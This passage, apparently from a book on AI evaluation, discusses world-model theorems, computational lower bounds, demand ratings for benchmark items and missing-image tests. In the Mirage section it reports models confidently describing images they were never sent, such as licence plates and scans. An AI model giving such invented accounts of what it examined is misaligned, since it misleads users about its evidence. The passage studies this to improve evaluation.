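Suppose that P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 11, the error is at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, which makes the estimate very rough. At depth 101, the limit falls to √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate, since an agent with δ = 0.9 has about the same limit at depth 1,001. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.015 when δ is 0.1. This is more than P itself, so the agent's behaviour need not reveal that the event can happen at all.

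The proof reads the probabilities off the agent's choices between two goals. For the sticky door, it works roughly like this:

1. Offer the robot two alternatives. It can step left and then push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. Or it can step right and then push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The door closes again after each push.
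2. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its first step is in effect a bet.
3. If r is 2, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 62% chance of opening more often, so the best possible agent steps right. If r is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it steps left.
4. Try every r from 0 to 10 and note where the robot switches from right to left. The best possible agent switches between 2 and 3 only if P is between about 0.26 and 0.35.

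An agent with δ = 0.1 can choose the worse bet when the two are almost equally good. This widens the range slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.36. Using more pushes, and therefore deeper goals, narrows the range.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

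A companion theorem shows that agents pursuing only immediate goals don't need a world model. To open the door on the next step, the robot only has to know that pushing works better than its other actions. It can choose the best action without knowing whether a push opens the door 30% or 90% of the time, so nobody can work out the probability from its choices. The need for a model therefore comes from planning over several steps.

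Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose at random. For randomising agents, the proof requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between left and right would win half of its bets on the door, and so could reach δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the door. The error bound is also somewhat larger. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 trials (a goal of depth 201 by Cifuentes's count), the error is at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 under the original formula.

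Cifuentes also weakens the requirement that the agent be good at every kind of goal, showing that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The goal "at most three openings in ten pushes" has 176 alternatives, because each sequence of results that satisfies it counts separately.

### Information without a procedure

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not how the agent uses that information. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent plans with its world model. One robot might estimate the probability that the door will open and calculate which bet is better, while another might look up the correct first step for each r in a stored list. The theorem holds for both, because an observer can work out the probability from the list as easily as from the calculation.

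The theorem can hold for every possible system, even though a lookup table could solve any benchmark, because a big enough table of good actions is itself a world model in the theorem's sense. As with Levesque's broad definition of addition, the requirement holds partly because so much counts as meeting it. It is still informative, because it means that nobody can build a general agent without somehow obtaining accurate information about its environment. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent imagines the future, even though the term "world model" may bring that to mind.

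Richens and colleagues avoid an even weaker definition of a model. An influential 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under that theorem, a policy of taking the same action in every state could count as a model. Their own definition requires the policy to determine the actual probabilities.

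Proofs can also show what a task doesn't require. Suppose two features of an environment always change together because one causes the other. An agent can achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which is the cause, since the same probabilities fit both directions. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent does need causal knowledge to adapt to a wide range of changes in the environment itself. So pursuing new goals and coping with new environments have different requirements, though people might describe both as flexibility.

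### Problems that take many steps in a row

Other proofs concern how much computation a problem needs. They matter for language models because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. When it answers immediately, the input passes through each layer once, however long it is. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but the number of steps that can build on one another doesn't grow with the length of the input. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it runs through all its layers again for each word, so it can take more successive steps on longer problems.

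One task gives a model five cups in a row and a list of instructions, each of which rearranges them, and asks where every cup ends up. A model that writes down the new order after each instruction only has to apply one instruction at a time. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer that answers without writing anything down first, and whose numbers have limited precision, can solve only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve. Theorists conjecture that these circuits can't solve the cup problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no amount of training will enable such a transformer to do so.

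Some other proofs don't depend on a conjecture. One is about chains of lookups, in which each answer determines the next lookup, as in the question about Dallas. For a chain of L lookups, a language model with L layers may have to be exponentially larger than one with L + 1 layers. The task becomes exponentially easier if the model can write L intermediate steps.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) also gives a proof that doesn't rely on conjectures. It compares standard transformers with hybrids, which add a component that updates a running memory as the model reads. It proves that standard transformers sometimes need longer scratchpads (the text a model writes before it answers) than hybrids, and that a scratchpad whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length isn't always enough. (The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.) A proof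 that a transformer must write out its steps therefore doesn't show that every system must, because the need can come from the transformer's design.

### From a family of problems to a finite test

The theory is about an unlimited family of problems, but a benchmark always has a longest item, so the theory does not show that a benchmark made of cup puzzles requires written steps. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs. This turns 1,024 instructions into 512, then 256, and after ten rounds into one. A large enough network with layers for ten rounds could solve every puzzle of that length without writing anything. If the puzzles are published, a network could also memorise the answers.

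A lower bound is a proof that no method of a stated kind can solve a problem with less than a given amount of some resource, such as steps. It usually applies to the hardest cases of each length, which may rarely appear in a test. In addition, for example, a long chain in which each carry depends on the one before requires neighbouring pairs of digits that each add up to 9. Two random digits do so with probability 1/10, so five neighbouring pairs all do so only once in 100,000 cases, and a network that mishandles such chains can still score highly.

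The world-model theorem is closer to being usable with a finite test. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of n composite goals, not every goal of depth n. Testers could in principle choose such a set to find out whether an agent's behaviour encodes a particular probability. But a typical benchmark's items aren't variations on one bet, and its score averages results from unrelated tasks, so a system can do well without meeting the theorem's conditions in any single environment. Even the latest ARC benchmark, whose interactive games require a system to act, tests far fewer goals than the theorem assumes.

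Testers can narrow the gap by drawing new items at random from a very large family. As Shieber's calculations about conversations showed, a high score on such items is good evidence that a system can handle a large share of the family, but it isn't evidence that the system can handle the rare, hard cases on which a lower bound may depend.

Lower bounds are more useful for predicting failure. If the conjecture about shallow circuits is correct, any fixed transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied will eventually fail as the list of instructions gets longer, if it isn't allowed to write out its steps. The proof doesn't establish the length at which this will happen, and it gives no reason to expect failure on the short lists a benchmark is likely to contain.

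### When nobody can think of a faster method

People who claim that a benchmark requires a certain process have usually looked for another way to solve the items and not found one, which doesn't prove that none exists. The history of multiplication shows how unreliable such a search can be, even when experts have been looking for a long time.

According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, mathematicians believed for millennia that the school method was the fastest, until 1960, when the 23-year-old Karatsuba discovered the faster method described above. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the minimum number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers is proportional to n log n. For numbers with a million digits, this is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with a trillion for the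 school method.

David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven eventually found an algorithm that takes on the order of n log n steps. They said they had verified only the upper bound in the conjecture, meaning that they proved this many steps are enough but didn't rule out a faster algorithm. The mathematician Joshua Cooper told Communications of the ACM that the field had reached "what people believe is the truth".

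In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published an algorithm that needs slightly fewer steps. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator who called this probably the most shocking of the hundreds of results OpenAI released together, because very few people would have predicted that anyone could break the barrier. The release also included a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies and is central to fast multiplication. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999.

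With that exponent, the improvement saves less than one step in a billion for any input that would fit in the universe. Lemire (2019) had already complained that Harvey and van der Hoeven's algorithm might need numbers with more digits than there are atoms in the universe before it became useful. So the claim that multiplication requires n log n steps turned out to be false for the unlimited family of problems, but this makes no difference to any multiplication that anyone will ever do. A claim can also be true of the whole family but false of every item in a benchmark.

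Other long-standing beliefs about necessary steps were refuted in the same month. Aaronson reports that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman refuted two roughly 50-year-old conjectures using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Later in October, he reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns checking whether a logical formula can be true. The table leaves out constant factors.

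| Problem | Steps that researchers thought necessary | Steps in the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | n log n | Slightly fewer |
| Find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero | About n^2 | n^1.9992 |
| Find the shortest routes between all pairs of n places | About n^3 | n^2.9995 |
| Decide whether a formula with n variables and three terms per clause can be true | Exponential in n | Roughly exp(n/√log n) |

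These beliefs had much better support than most claims about benchmarks, because they concerned exactly defined problems and specialists had tried for decades to find faster methods. Their failure doesn't make expert opinion worthless. OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and which many specialists had doubted. But if expert conjectures about well-defined problems can turn out to be false after fifty years, a reader's inability to think of another way to answer a few hundred questions is weak evidence that no other way exists.

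Proofs that rest on a conjecture have the same weakness. For example, computer scientists had proved that attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate the words of its input to one another, takes nearly quadratic time in the length of the input. Their proof assumed a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which must be false if the hypothesis itself is false. Attention may still take that long, but this proof no longer establishes it.

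### Lower bounds within a stated model

OpenAI returned to the Fourier transform in November 2026. As Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the company's new paper gives a faster algorithm and a lower bound on the work any circuit must do to compute the transform.

This is a much stronger kind of claim than the old belief about n log n, because it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. But it applies only to the linear-circuit model, in which each step multiplies two earlier results by fixed numbers and adds the products. The proof doesn't rule out a faster program that multiplies two of its intermediate results together or manipulates their individual digits, because such a program is outside the model.

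OpenAI also published a lower bound for multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method for two n × n matrices takes about n^3 steps, and a long series of improvements had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Many hoped to bring it arbitrarily close to 2. In October, OpenAI reduced it to 2.25, and in November it published a paper arguing that no arithmetic circuit can do better. According to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the paper's exact bound is that any arithmetic circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. The computer-checked part of the argument covers only circuits that don't divide. Kasanmascheff also reports a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best possible exponent is 2.

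This bound can reveal little about a particular item. For multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, for example, it implies only that a circuit needs at least 12 multiplications or divisions. Strassen's method uses 49, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found a method that uses 48. Even if the bound holds, the true minimum could be anywhere from 12 to 48.

Useful lower bounds are also rare. Checking a list for duplicates is a very simple task, and theorists have tried since the early 1970s to prove that the number of logic gates it needs grows faster than the length of the list. For general circuits, they had proved only linear growth for problems of this kind. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a possible proof of faster growth in OpenAI's matrix paper, where the model had used it as an intermediate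 step.

A proof of this kind needs an exact definition of the problem and a list of the operations a solver may use. Both exist for finding duplicates. Commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension have no agreed definition, and a language model may use any operation that training produces. People who claim that a benchmark requires one of these abilities therefore have to rely on their judgement of what its questions demand.

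## How well demands can be rated from the wording of questions

Psychologists have long judged what tests demand of people, and their experience suggests that reading the questions isn't enough. Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, is an intelligence test made of visual puzzles. A typical puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from several options. A careful reader can often spot the rules behind a grid, such as a shape that grows from left to right. In *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell studied how people find those rules.

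Carpenter and colleagues recorded students' eye movements, asked students to think aloud, and wrote two computer programs that solved the puzzles. The students mostly compared neighbouring figures in pairs and worked out one rule at a time. One program did about as well as a typical student and the other about as well as the best. The better program could find more abstract rules and keep track of more goals at once, and they concluded that these two abilities separate high scorers from the rest. People need to keep track of goals because they solve the puzzle piece by piece, so this demand isn't visible in the puzzle itself.

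In 1983, the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two kinds of evidence about a test. Construct representation is an account of the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items. Nomothetic span is the pattern of correlations between the test's scores and other measures. Psychologists knew that scores on Raven's matrices correlated with other intelligence tests decades before Carpenter and colleagues explained how people solve them. A claim that a benchmark requires a certain process is about construct representation.

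Different people can solve the same item in different ways. Colin MacLeod, Earl Hunt and Nancy Mathews showed this in 1978 with a simple task. Students read a sentence such as "the plus is above the star", looked at a picture and said whether the two matched. Most students seemed to put the picture into words and compare it with the sentence, but some turned the sentence into a mental image. Students who used words were faster if they had higher verbal ability, and those who used images were faster if they had higher spatial ability. So someone rating whether this task demands verbal or spatial ability would have no single right answer.

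Studies like these take a lot of work for a single test, so some researchers who want to compare dozens of AI benchmarks now use demand ratings instead. A demand rating is a score that a rater gives an item, after reading it, for how much of a certain ability it requires.

### The General Scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, set out a method that works like this:

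1. Choose the scales. There are 18. Eleven are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for kinds of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two are for things that make an item harder without calling on a further ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item has already appeared on the internet or in textbooks, and volume depends on how long a competent person needs to finish it.
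2. Write a rubric for each scale. It describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three sample tasks for each level. As a rule of thumb, people who can solve an item become about ten times rarer with each level.
3. Have a language model rate the items. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each item together with one rubric at a time, reasoned in writing and chose a level. It did this for 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. Each item also has a nineteenth score, unguessability, which is the chance of getting it wrong by guessing.
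4. Measure each system's abilities. Zhou and colleagues gave the items to 15 language models. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, they used only items that GPT-4o had rated 3 for logical reasoning and no higher than 3 for anything else. They then fitted a curve to show how success falls as the level rises. A system's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the items right, and its 18 abilities make up its ability profile.
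5. Predict success on new items. For each system, a separate statistical model learns from the 19 scores which items that system is likely to get right.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had a measured ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. Adding harder questions to the test should leave this figure unchanged but would lower the model's average score.

One example from Zhou and colleagues is a logic puzzle in which the solver must say what follows about A and E if every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. They suggest it might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. Its unguessability would be 75% if it came with four options, and higher if the solver had to write an answer. A system with a logical reasoning ability of only 2 would probably fail, and someone using the method would attribute the failure to the gap between 2 and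 4.

The correct answer is that nothing follows, and a solver can reach it in several ways. It can draw overlapping circles and see that the As may or may not be Es. It can notice that "some Bs are Cs" doesn't connect the As to the Cs. Or it may have learned that puzzles with "some" in the middle of a chain of premises usually have no conclusion, and answer without checking this one. The rating is 4 in every case, because the rater sees only the puzzle.

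### How closely raters agree

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the study's authors rated 50 items on each of the 18 scales, with three people rating each item. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index on which 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as spread out as random ones. Researchers usually regard values above 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before they discussed their differences, ranging from 0.70 for knowledge of social science to 0.91 on three scales. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86.

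This index is lenient, though. On a six-level scale, two ratings that differ by one level still score about 0.83, so GPT-4o could be one level away from the human rating on most items and still average 0.86.

Even if GPT-4o's ratings agreed perfectly with people's, that would not show that they describe what an item demands of a machine. GPT-4o learned from text that people wrote, so it may share their ideas about what a puzzle demands. The levels also depend on how few people can solve an item, so the ratings describe what the item requires of a person. Zhou and colleagues accept that human judgement isn't a gold standard here, and they look for further support in how well the ratings predict success.

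### What successful prediction shows

Zhou and colleagues score their predictions by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that a system got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect.

They tested the predictor on new items from familiar benchmarks, on unseen tasks, and on unseen benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) later published the study in *Nature* under the same title. In the supplement, they tried predictors that used only some of the scores. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

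| What the predictor used | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scores | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 ability and knowledge ratings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings still work fairly well on new benchmarks. A simpler predictor, which averaged numerical representations of the words in each question, fell to 0.48, about chance level. So the ratings reflect something about difficulty that carries over between benchmarks and doesn't depend on the vocabulary of a particular subject, such as chemistry.

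The results were worse for the strongest system, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar benchmarks to 0.71 on new ones, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues partly blame a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models like GPT-4o on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar benchmarks, and AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that were correct.

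Predicting which items a system will fail doesn't show how it solves the others. Atypicality, volume and unguessability don't describe any way of thinking, but those three scores alone reach 0.74 on familiar benchmarks. The ratings for abilities and kinds of knowledge add a lot, but they could be adding information about difficulty in general. Suppose a system answered logic puzzles only by recalling similar ones. Puzzles rated 4 for logical reasoning are probably rarer in its training text than puzzles rated 1, so it would fail on them more often. The ratings would predict its failures well, even though it never reasoned logically.

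The same rating can also matter more for some systems than for others. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues list the scores that contributed most to the predictions for each family of models. Logical reasoning came second for Meta's Llama models, but it wasn't among the top ten for a family of small DeepSeek models. This might mean the two families solve the items differently. It might also be a statistical accident, because logical reasoning ratings correlate strongly with ratings for learning and abstraction, and a predictor can use either.

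If an item really requires logical reasoning, knowledge can't make up for a lack of it. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that compares a system's ability with the item's demand on each scale, turns each gap into a chance of success and averages the chances. The formula did best, with an AUROC of 0.76, when the average let strengths partly make up for weaknesses. Two other versions, one that penalised a single weakness more heavily and one that penalised it less, each reached 0.74. This is only slight evidence against strict requirements, because averaging also smooths out errors in the ratings.

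Carpenter and colleagues could say more about process because their programs specified every step, which they could compare with what students looked at and said. Demand ratings don't specify steps, so they can't be checked in this way.

The ratings are more useful for identifying demands that a benchmark's name leaves out. Zhou and colleagues found that the items in one benchmark, which is based on civil service exams and meant to test logical reasoning, also have considerable demands on most of the other scales. A system could therefore do badly on it for reasons unrelated to logic. Tests with the same label can also differ greatly in difficulty. According to Microsoft, a model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

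### When two models rate the same items

GPT-4o was the only model that rated items for the main results above. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted the General Scales method to a different list of 18 abilities to help organisations decide which work to give to AI systems. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each rate nearly 20,000 benchmark items.

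Prunty and colleagues measured agreement partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if both raters put the items in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows seven of the 18 abilities.

| Ability | Rank correlation | Items rated within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want) | 0.81 | 88% |
| Causal reasoning | 0.67 | 94% |
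| Planning | 0.53 | 89% |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 77% |
| Mental simulation (imagining what might happen) | 0.38 | 78% |
| Attention and inhibitory control | 0.09 | 79% |
| Prospective memory (remembering to do what one planned) | −0.03 | 82% |

For prospective memory, the two models' ratings were within one level on 82% of the items but showed no agreement on which items needed more of it. Ratings can easily be close when raters use only a few of the levels. The General Scales study measured agreement with an index that rewards closeness, so its high figures may hide some disagreement of this kind.

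Prunty and colleagues dropped attention and prospective memory, and averaged the two models' ratings for the other 16 abilities. Some of the disagreement between the models was systematic. For example, GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini for memory of facts. If two capable models with the same rubric disagree about how much working memory an item needs, one person's impression from looking through a benchmark is unlikely to be more reliable.

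A system's successes and failures also gave little basis for telling the 16 remaining abilities apart, because items that demanded a lot of one ability usually demanded a lot of several others. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged the 16 into eight, combining planning, mental simulation, spatial reasoning and memory for learned skills, for instance, into a single ability. They point out that the merged abilities may still be distinct and that the available items may just happen to require them together. If a system fails on the items with the highest ratings for planning, its problem could therefore just as well be with mental simulation or spatial reasoning.

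They also had to decide how far a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. They chose the setting that best recovered the known abilities of 20 simulated systems overall. The simulated systems followed the rule that the analysis assumed, so this doesn't show that real systems do.

In another part of the study, 410 employees each chose the five most important activities in their job and the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. They seldom picked metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), spatial reasoning or object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight). Prunty and colleagues suspect that people use these abilities without noticing. Someone reading a benchmark's questions could easily overlook them for the same reason and underestimate what the questions demand of people.

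Prunty and colleagues say that demand ratings describe what a task requires of a human, while an AI system may get the same result in another way. In programming, for example, they think people rely heavily on planning and on memory for learned skills, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. They conclude that researchers can't tell from the ratings alone where this happens, and have to compare the ratings with how systems perform in actual use.

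### Using answers instead of wording

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, describes another approach, which ignores the wording and uses only data on which models got which questions right. If the models that do well on one group of questions also tend to do well on another, the method treats both groups as drawing on the same ability. It also estimates how hard each question is and how well each one separates strong models from weak ones.

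Ai2 applied this to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning, without information about what any of the benchmarks were for. It found the same two each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

Most benchmarks matched their labels, but BBQ did not. It tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually count it as a safety benchmark. Across the 100 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and only −0.06 with safety. A reader would probably see its question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber as a test of age prejudice. Ai2 explains that BBQ also requires a model to keep track of who is who and draw conclusions from the evidence, so a low score may partly reflect poor reasoning.

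The answer patterns also help predict whether a model will get a particular question right. The method's predictions were correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumed the model would do about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. However, the plain average score was slightly better for predicting how models would rank on unseen questions.

The number of dimensions depends on which models and benchmarks are analyzed, so finding two doesn't necessarily conflict with using 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier studies of this type, one of which found three underlying abilities and the other only one. Ai2 says that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that its results may not apply to newer systems, since all the models it used came out by March 2025. The names of the dimensions are also a matter of interpretation.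 The general reasoning dimension correlates at 0.97 with MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects, so "general knowledge and ability" might describe it just as well.

In Embretson's terms, this is evidence about nomothetic span, and a shortcut that many of the 100 models share could still look like a single ability. Demand ratings could also miss the shortcut, because a reader may not notice a cue that works for a model. To find it, a tester has to change the questions, for example by removing the part that the reasoning should depend on.

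## Questions answered without the step they seem to need

A missing-input test directly checks the claim that a system needs a particular input to answer a question. If someone says that a system must look at an X-ray, for example, a tester can remove the X-ray and see whether the system still answers correctly. The tester then compares the accuracy without the X-ray with the accuracy expected from random guessing and the accuracy on the complete question.

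In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks meant to measure visual understanding. They sent the usual questions and instructions but left out the images, and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Of the benchmarks, MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects, Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos, and the other three cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscope images (MicroVQA) and medicine in general (MedXpertQA-MM).

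MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 questions with five options each, so a random guesser would get about 400 right, or 20%. GPT-5.1 got 43.9% right without the images (877 questions) and 65.5% with them. Luck can't explain the 877, since a random guesser would get more than 450 right less than once in a hundred attempts. If the model knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.439, which makes k about 0.30. So roughly 600 of the questions appear to be answerable without the image.

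Asadi and colleagues report that in every pairing of a model with a benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The paper also gives exact figures for nine of the pairings, which the table shows as accuracy without images plus the gain from adding them, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
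|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8 + 17.7 | 44.9 + 18.6 | 32.1 + 36.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9 + 21.6 | 49.2 + 16.7 | 37.9 + 39.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9 + 28.1 | 49.6 + 18.4 | 44.6 + 36.4 |

Two of the nine don't fit the claim, because Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM than it scored without them. The comparison also includes lucky guesses in the accuracy without images. VQA-RAD's questions have yes or no answers, so random guessing would score 50%, and images could add at most another 50 points. The images contributed more than the text in three of the six pairings on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro after chance accuracy (20% and 25%, respectively) is subtracted.

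The models answered many questions without the step that the benchmarks seem to need, but they don't necessarily ignore images when they have them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM doubled when it could see the images, so it must have used many of them. Asadi and colleagues say they aren't claiming that models never use images.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as what number is on a licence plate, and gave them to the models without the images. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

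The descriptions were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the licence plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify an object in the sky, GPT-4.1 named Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon, and each described visible features to support its answer. On the benchmarks, a model could describe an imaginary scan and still choose the right option. A reader who saw only the written reasoning would conclude that the model had examined the scan, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition suggested that it had carried a 1.

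The wording of the instructions also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that a model that acts as if it has an image can draw on associations that it doesn't use when guessing. They haven't identified the mechanism, and the model may just answer more cautiously when told to guess. Either way, the usual method of asking for a guess will underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

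The models may have scored well because they had seen the test questions in training. To test whether a model could do well without having seen them, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On test questions held back from training, it beat all the leading models and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The original model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have learned regularities in the questions and options. Some of these may be medical knowledge, such as which conditions are common, and others may come from how a person or model wrote the questions.

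### Correct answers by luck

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions from ten domains, with and without the images. For 2,190 of the questions (46.1%), at least one model answered correctly without the image.

For almost half of the questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, so the share of questions that don't need the image may be smaller. If five systems guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that random guessing would have produced at least one correct answer on 69.9% of their multiple-choice questions, compared with 61.0% for the models. The models did worse than chance partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned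 nothing. The open-ended questions are more informative, because a random guess has almost no chance of being right, and at least one model was correct on 17.5% of them.

The images mattered much more in some domains than in others. The table gives averages over the five models for seven of the ten.

| Subject of the questions | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% |
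| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 34% | 88% |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% |
| General medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% |

The gain ranged from 0.012 (1.2 percentage points) for MedXpertQA-MM to 0.773 for scanned documents. But in the March study, images added 21.6 points for GPT-5.1 and 39.9 for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, so the 0.012 isn't a property of the medical questions themselves. Ahmed and colleagues used different models and limited the length of their answers, which cut off some of the longer ones. A small gain may therefore mean that the solver couldn't use the image, even if the image contained useful information.

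Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to discourage models from ignoring images. A model that ignores the image but otherwise predicts as well as possible loses only the information the image adds beyond the question. If a question's wording makes "yes" 95% likely, this is at most 0.29 bits, compared with up to 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so models never learn how to handle them.

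They therefore trained models to decline when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of blank images that the model treated as real fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, averaged over four training runs. Its accuracy with the right image stayed about the same, although it wrongly declined more often. After this training, the model would give almost no correct answers on a test with blank images, even though the questions contain the same clues as before. A model can therefore score poorly without the image because it has learned to decline, while still relying on the wording whenever it has an image.

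### Looking inside models that have the image

A missing-input test can't directly show how a model answers when nothing is missing. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tried to find this out from the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

The researchers first looked for answers that didn't depend on the image, meaning that the model gave the same answer, in similar words, when the image was absent. For contrast, they used questions that the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They also rephrased each question four times and looked for rewordings that moved the model's response from one group to the other. This gave them pairs of examples with the same image and nearly the same question.

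They then trained probes (simple classifiers like those Yan used to look for carries) on these pairs, using the model's internal state while it had the image. The probes told the two groups apart 72% of the time in Ovis and 61% in Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words of the response reached 65% and 52%. The internal state therefore seems to contain some information that the response doesn't reveal, but not enough to judge individual answers reliably.

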